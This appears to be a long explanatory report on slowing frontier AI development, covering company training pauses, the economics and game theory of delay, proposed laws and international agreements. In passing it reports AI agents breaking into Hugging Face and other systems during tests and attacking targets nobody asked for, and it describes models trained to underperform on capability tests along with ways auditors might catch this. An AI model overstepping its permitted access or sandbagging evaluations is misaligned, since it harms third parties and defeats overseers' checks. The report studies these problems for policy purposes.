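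| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Followed break-ins during tests | Company's judgement | Several weeks in summer |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | A higher internal standard, no incident | Satisfactory security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Better classifiers | No end date |
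| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | End of that model's training | Passage of time | 14 days for each model |

The halts with known lengths are short even by the standards of AI. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. They would nearly triple in the six months the 2023 letter asked for. Each halt could have held back at most this much progress, because other work continued. For instance, while Anthropic waits to start pretraining its next model, it can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning.

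Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair as it applies to Anthropic, since six weeks would use up most of a two-month lead. But if its rivals carried on, the delay would barely slow AI development overall.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's delay is hard to verify, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. If so, the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it. The blog accepts that something probably did move, since a company risks legal trouble if its prospectus is false.

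The blog is more sceptical about the cost of the six-week delay. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that currently bring in money arrived on time. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to the Associated Press. That rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss, though it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because funds that track a major share index had to buy Anthropic stock that day.

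In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but he considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate. The disagreement is therefore about both whether Anthropic really waited and what standard it is trying to reach.

OpenAI's September pause was also hard to follow from outside. The company had been training again for three weeks when it announced the resumption on 23 October. During the recombinant DNA moratorium, scientists could see what their colleagues published, but AI companies publish much less about how they train their models, and rivals can see few traces of a training run. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture employee-like access to its models. Evaluators with such access might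 be able to confirm that a run had not started, if the company let them say so.

### Whether rivals followed

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI systems can become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new level. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) mentions no new delay. OpenAI instead cited its September pause, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost", and complained that it must make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

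A day later, Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. No company had announced a matching delay by then, but one day is too soon to conclude that none will.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Five months later, it dropped that condition for a six-week delay. This suggests that a leading company will accept a short delay on its own, but it is little evidence that one would accept a six-month delay, which would give every rival time to catch up.

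### What the companies did with the time

All eight measures in the table concern the safety or security of the models. The companies used the time to isolate their computers, protect model weights, improve alignment or block misuse. None of the halts was meant to give schools, courts or benefit offices time to prepare, and a company has no authority to prepare them. The gain-of-function pause led to a new government procedure because the government that ordered it could also write the rules. OpenAI could repair its own network in 11 days, but no ministry could have retrained its caseworkers in that time, even if it had known about the pause.

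The September pause did help some people outside OpenAI. While testing the company's defences, agents found a flaw in Brotli, a tool that common web software uses to compress data. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after hearing from OpenAI. Every organisation that uses the affected software still has to install the update.

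## The argument for slowing down, premise by premise

A company that stops training for 11 days delays very little, so OpenAI needed only a modest benefit to justify its September pause. An industry-wide slowdown of a year or more would delay much more and needs a stronger argument. The usual one has four premises:

1. AI progress is outrunning both safety research and society's ability to adapt.
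2. People would use the extra time to catch up on both.
3. The harm this avoids is greater than the benefits it delays.
4. Slowing down would not simply hand the lead to someone worse.

The second and third are matters of degree, so they could be true of a six-month delay and false of a ten-year one.

### A ban, a slower pace or full speed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go furthest. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams (2026). Sanders compares the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

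The bill's pause and its permanent ban need different defences. The pause would allow time to write rules, so it depends on the four premises. The permanent ban makes sense only if people could never control such a system, or if its benefits could never justify the risk.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI development to slow down but not stop. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

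Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If Amodei said yes, his objection to a pause would mostly be that rivals might not join it.

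President Trump opposes slowing down mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the company heads' warnings a hoax. He also thinks the government already has enough power over AI companies. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* quotes him as saying it has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over them.

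Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks America should develop AI fast even without a Chinese rival. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* quotes him as saying that it should do so "irrespective of anybody else", but that companies should never ship unsafe products. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it would probably lose money in a slowdown.

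Huang and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Huang also says a company should stop and get things right if it feels a product is out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. But he trusts companies to decide that themselves and sees no need for new laws, while Amodei wants limits on every leading company before anything goes badly wrong.

### Whether safety work is falling behind

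Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has the best argument against the first premise. He thinks trust and alignment are becoming the most important ways for AI products to stand out, and that companies risk heavy liability if their models cause harm. If he is right, competition makes models safer as well as more capable, and safety work need not fall behind. Mint reports that Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns without any law requiring it.

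The threat of losing customers or being sued gives companies enough reason to prevent harms that customers notice and courts can price, but not the largest harms. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage and would cost $10 billion to fix. The expected damage is $20 billion, so fixing the flaw is worthwhile for society. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, and it saves money by leaving the flaw alone.

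The incidents of 2026 also suggest that safety work is behind. Models from several companies got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed indefinitely. The incidents are weaker evidence that safety work is falling further behind, because companies that look harder for misbehaviour will find more of it.

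Even if safety research is behind, companies could speed it up without slowing AI progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In the model, taking extra computing power for safety from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows progress.

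In a scenario where full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the chance to 51%. If full speed carries a 25% chance, the same policy cuts it to 14%. In both cases, the best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. These figures rest on the scenario's risk judgements and are not estimates of the real danger, but they suggest that an argument for more safety research is not automatically an argument for slowing down.

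However, the answer changes for a company that uses more than about 64% of its computing power for capability research, because slowing that research then harms customers less. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that can expand safety research with less harm to customers by slowing capability research.

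### What a year of delay has to teach

A calculation shows how much the argument depends on its second premise. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but had a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a loss of 300. The expected value of adopting it now is 100 minus 30, or 70.

Now suppose society waits a year, which reduces the benefits to 90. If the year's research exposes half of the bad cases in time, there is a 5% chance that society finds the fault and abandons the system, gaining and losing nothing. There is a 95% chance that it adopts the system and gets the 90, which adds 85.5 to the expected value. The overall chance of losing 300 is still 5%, which subtracts 15. The expected value is 70.5, slightly better than adopting now.

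If the year of waiting reveals only a fifth of the bad cases, society adopts the system 98% of the time and still faces an 8% chance of the loss. The expected value is then 88.2 minus 24, or 64.2, so society would have done better not to wait.

| Share of bad cases exposed in time | Value if a year of benefits is lost | Value if all ten years of benefits start a year late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
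| A fifth | 64.2 | 74 |
| Half | 70.5 | 80 |
| All | 81 | 90 |

In the middle column, the delay has to expose at least 48% of the bad cases to be worthwhile, while in the last column almost any learning is enough. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree about the risks but disagree about whether the benefits are lost or only delayed. A patient who dies during the year loses them for good, but a firm that installs the same software a year later may lose little.

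Repairing a fault is worth more than exposing it, because society can use a repaired system. If researchers could repair half of the bad cases during the year, the figure in the middle column would be 75. Repairing a third would be enough to break even.

Critics of a slowdown can reasonably ask why anyone expects to learn this much. Amodei agrees with them that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense, because models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment risks, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He is well placed to judge, but nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research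 removes.

The premise is weaker when applied to society's adaptation. Amodei is right that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, but none of the five government plans examined earlier commits anyone to a specific action if AI advances faster than the plan allows for.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Economists have studied the same trade-off for whole economies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage there continues.

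Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should therefore adopt the technology once

yearly gain > chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

The safest sectors pass this test first, and the others follow as the chance of disaster falls.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. After t years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming is

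0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. Putting these numbers into the model's formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology by each date:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
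|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Oddly, the faster-growing technology spreads more slowly. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short wait gives up little by comparison. The result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output; if the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

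The estimate of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on the guess that a disaster would take 20 years to appear, and it is not a forecast for AI. If a disaster typically appeared within two years, the chance that one is still coming would fall to 3% after only four years.

The model depends on other important assumptions: some adoption is irreversible, damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, and society doesn't mind risk for its own sake. It further assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If people learned mainly by using it, waiting would teach them much less. Gans (2024) also models adoption when the harms of AI are uncertain. Gan summarises that work as showing that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that such learning might justify experiments in a few sectors, and that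 faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

More importantly, their model is about adoption, not development. In it, the new technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of dangerous uses for longer, for example by barring it from the riskiest sectors until the danger has fallen, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should train its next AI model later.

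*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) covers development and deployment, and allows for society to learn both by waiting and by scaling up. It recommends a limit on how much a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It proves that no other policy does better in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much harm it is willing to ignore. The limit still lets a company go slower, which it usually does because it has seen, or expects to see, a reason for caution. But the proof assumes that the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled up and enforce the limit.

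### The cost of delayed medicine

The most serious objection to the third premise comes from medicine. Amodei, who supports slowing down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will bring such cures, a slowdown will delay them, and some patients will die who could have been saved.

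Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on threats to humanity's survival, makes an extreme version of the case against delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because people will die without it too, at a rate of about 170,000 a day. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone, since 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40. If it would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

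If safety work steadily reduces the risk, the best delay before launch in Bostrom's models is often a few years. The delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, while under very slow progress waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. He often favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers would learn most from studying the real system.

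The figure of 170,000 deaths a day also gives a rough test of a one-year delay. That is 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose AI would prevent all of them from the day it arrived. Counting only lives, the delay would break even if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. AI would at first prevent far fewer deaths, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach patients. If it prevented a tenth of the 62 million, a cut of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

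Someone who believes that AI carries a substantial risk, and that a year of research would noticeably reduce it, is therefore justified in waiting despite the large losses from delay. Anyone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does for the years to 2030, will see only the losses. Each additional year must also reduce the risk enough to justify the further delay, so the test can support waiting two years without supporting a wait of 20.

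Bostrom counts only people alive now, and he acknowledges that including the future generations that human extinction would prevent could in theory justify very long delays. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who says he fears an AI apocalypse within his lifetime, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

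If frontier AI development slowed, hospitals would still have today's models. Many have barely begun to use them, so they could keep benefiting from them for years. Slowing down would mainly harm patients whose treatment depends on discoveries that only stronger models could make, and nobody knows how many such patients there are.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan separates the risk of creating a more capable model from the risk of living with one. The second risk builds up each month as people misuse the model or it acts against their intentions. If that risk were 0.1% a month, an extra year at the same level would add about 1.2 percentage points. The delay would have to reduce later risks by more than this to be worthwhile.

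### A jump after the pause

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training models but keep installing chips and inventing better methods, they will have much more to train with when they resume. Bostrom warns that this "overhang" could cause explosive advances, which would be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

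If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's model, it will have four times as much after a one-year pause. The company could then skip an intermediate AI model that it would otherwise have trained, released and learned from.

This objection is stronger against a pause that ends all at once than against a slower pace. A limit that rises in steps, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, prevents a fourfold jump even if companies have the chips for one. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they knew they could not use them for training. And the jump would probably not take AI further than it would have gone without the pause, since companies would have had the same chips and would also have learned from the models the pause kept them from training. The main danger is that society would have less time to adjust between one level of capability and the next.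 A government that orders a pause should decide in advance how fast companies may go when it ends.

### Who would gain from a slower pace

Trump's claim about China is the main objection to the fourth premise. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he says the race will have a winner and a loser, with no second place. If that is true, a slowdown that binds only American companies could put a less careful government in charge of the most powerful AI. But Trump also says the United States is leading "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can delay somewhat without losing it. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes. How much delay is safe depends on the size of the lead and on whether rivals would adopt and keep the same limits.

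David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspects the leading American companies would gain. He calls Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leaders would use safety rules to hold back newer rivals. He says a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission. He also points out that these companies could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their motives are not purely altruistic.

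Sacks may be right about the motives, but a company that fears being sued over a cyberattack presumably thinks the attack is possible. In advising companies to slow down on their own, he also ignores that they want common rules because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. Trump makes nearly the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt these companies. The same rules could hardly both protect the leading companies and ruin them, so their effect depends largely on whether they also apply to smaller developers.

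Some people who want much stricter rules share the suspicion. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

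Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says passing his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

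## Coordination: making a slower pace hold among rivals

A company that wants to slow down may still race because it can't rely on its rivals to slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. The right remedy depends on which model better describes AI companies.

### Two race games

Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 10. If only one races, it takes business worth 4 from its rival. Racing also raises the risk of a serious accident, which would hurt both companies whichever one caused it. The expected damage to each company is 3 if one races and only 4 if both do, because the first racer creates most of the risk.

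| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A races | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing if B slows (11 instead of 10) and also if B races (6 instead of 3). B is in the same position, so both race and get 6, although each would get 10 if both slowed. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

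Now suppose accidents are more dangerous, and the first racer costs each company 5 instead of 3.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| A races | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

This is an assurance game. A now prefers to slow down if B does, but should still race if B races. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. Two companies that both want to slow down can therefore end up racing because each is only 70% sure that the other will slow down.

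Fear of accidents removed the prisoner's dilemma, but a bigger prize can bring it back. If racing alone won business worth 6 instead of 4, A would get 11 by racing against a slower rival, which is more than it would get by going slowly too. The size of a company's lead also matters, because a company a year ahead can give up three months and still be first, while one two weeks ahead cannot.

In an assurance game, reliable checks may be enough, because they give each company confidence that its rival is also slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, checks work only if combined with penalties. A fine of 2 for racing would turn the game in the first table into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 3 would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. If auditors caught only half of the violations, the fines would have to be twice as large.

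We can't tell from public statements which game the companies are in. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same fits an assurance game, as does OpenAI's complaint that it can't tell whether rivals follow comparable standards. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for a joint slowdown, since it prefers a payoff of 10 to one of 6. A company's behavior once it could check on its rivals would be better evidence.

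Companies also face this choice repeatedly. The AI Futures Project suggests that if all of them trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each knowing that its rivals would speed up again if it cheated. It calls this arrangement very fragile, because one defection could restart the race. The threat of retaliation also wouldn't deter a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead.

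### What outsiders can check

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. But a building looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so someone has to check how the company uses the chips.

The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors inside each company check how it divides its computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. If it disguised capabilities research as safety research, it would be funding work that benefits its competitors.

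A company could still cheat by having a customer use its models to produce training data and then buying it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Even perfect accounting would miss some progress, because better methods get more out of the same chips.

A regulator could also require companies to declare large training runs before starting them. This works best if progress comes from a few huge runs, but it misses improvements from many smaller rounds of reinforcement learning. It also depends on companies reporting honestly, unless someone also checks the chips.

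Capability tests come closer to measuring what people worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden skills, and by having AI systems search the developer's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

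These methods can all miss a company's research on its unreleased models, such as those behind part of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. A company could therefore obey every rule about releases and still speed up its AI development internally.

Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, are the best available way to hold rivals to a slower pace. In his September essay, Amodei said they should check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

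Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to embedded evaluators, but says that neither has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Redactions also limit the evaluators' usefulness. An evaluator who sees everything but can publish little may satisfy a regulator who has the right to ask questions, but can't do much to reassure a rival.

Governments that distrust each other would need stronger checks, because a state can tamper with equipment in its own data centres. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware for these checks, such as taps that monitor the traffic between machines. Inspectors would also have to look for "dark compute", chips that a country keeps outside the agreement.

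### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, describes the law's five principles in detail, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds some information on the first two.

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and it would publicly disclose serious incidents.
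2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
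5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or use of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period directly targets internal research. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a 90-day-old model has a horizon about 40% shorter than a new one's. The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Such a model's horizon would be about 80% shorter than a new one's. Horizons are only a rough guide to how useful a model is for research, but by that measure Amodei's wait seems a moderate restraint, and Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days.

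The exemption for safety work leaves the same loophole as in Anthropic's trial. The AI Futures Project would like such exemptions in principle, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A cap is easy to measure, but it becomes less meaningful as developers learn to build stronger models with less computing power. A capability threshold stays tied to the danger. However, a regulator can confirm that a model has passed a threshold only after at least some of its training, so blocking a training run in advance would require a forecast. Amodei would let a qualified agency, such as CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, set the thresholds, and he doesn't propose any values himself.

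Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but suspects that a determined company could game any requirement. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability for harm just because they followed the rules. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass an AI law, but President Trump could veto it.

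### A letter, an accord and a draft treaty

Before Amodei's September essay, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone who thought it was too early to slow down could have signed, since the signatories requested only the means to do so. The AI Futures Project, which quotes the letter, published its own proposals a week later.

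The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name covers ordinary AI.) Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that each company should have internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

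Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard test. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, one company could choose a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to comply.

The administration's separate reviews of frontier models are also voluntary. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, a group of advocates asked him to publish the government's confidential framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Secret reviews may catch dangerous models, but they do little to help a company find out whether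 its rivals have slowed down.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that goes much further, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

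| | Employees' letter | White House accord | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes on duties | Nobody, as it is a request to the US government | Six companies | Countries that join |
| Limit on AI progress | None yet | None | Caps on training and a ban on some research |
| Who checks | Left to the proposed effort | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | International monitoring of chips and their use |
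| Penalty for breaking it | None | No legal penalty | Members may act against violators |

MIRI probably had good reason to choose the kind of computing cap that Amodei dislikes, because governments that don't trust each other can count chips more easily than they can agree on how dangerous a model is. MIRI accepts that better methods would weaken the cap, so it would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban would be far harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard. MIRI also acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

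### The American and Chinese governments after Shenzhen

In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a quick and credible way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who says it matters how the two sides define an incident and who answers at each end.

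US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

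Neither government has agreed to slow down or to let the other inspect its data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Chip policy makes cooperation harder. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Amodei wants even stricter controls because a longer American lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But the controls give Beijing a reason to see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back. Beijing might then refuse the inspections that a lasting agreement would need.

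Middle powers have less say over the pace, but some have leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Britain has the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

Burnham hopes to get his "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. The group includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. British testers could supply some of the technical work, though China may not regard them as neutral because Britain is a close American ally.

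### Competition law

American companies could break the law by agreeing with each other to slow down. Antitrust law is hostile to deals between competitors to limit what they produce, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models might face the same objection. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

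A government can solve this problem in straightforward ways if it wants to. If a law requires each company to wait 90 days, the companies don't need an agreement with each other, and they can lobby for that law together without breaking antitrust rules. Governments can also grant antitrust exemptions, as the American government did during the Covid-19 pandemic when it used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate.

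An exemption should still be narrow. Companies allowed to agree on release dates for their models might use that power to protect their profits, so it would be safer to let them share test results and safety methods and have a regulator set the dates.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not design their own regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says each of the three steps in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way.

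Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have a strong reason to apply for one. He thinks the evaluators might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, makes a similar complaint about funding and personal ties between Anthropic and safety organisations.

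Amodei's November outline would address part of this criticism by requiring companies to use the evaluators and giving government agencies the power to block a model. The evaluators' independence would remain a problem unless the law also settled who chose and paid them. A regulator could charge companies a fee, assign the evaluators itself and restrict where they worked afterwards. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can take a job at a bank they supervised.

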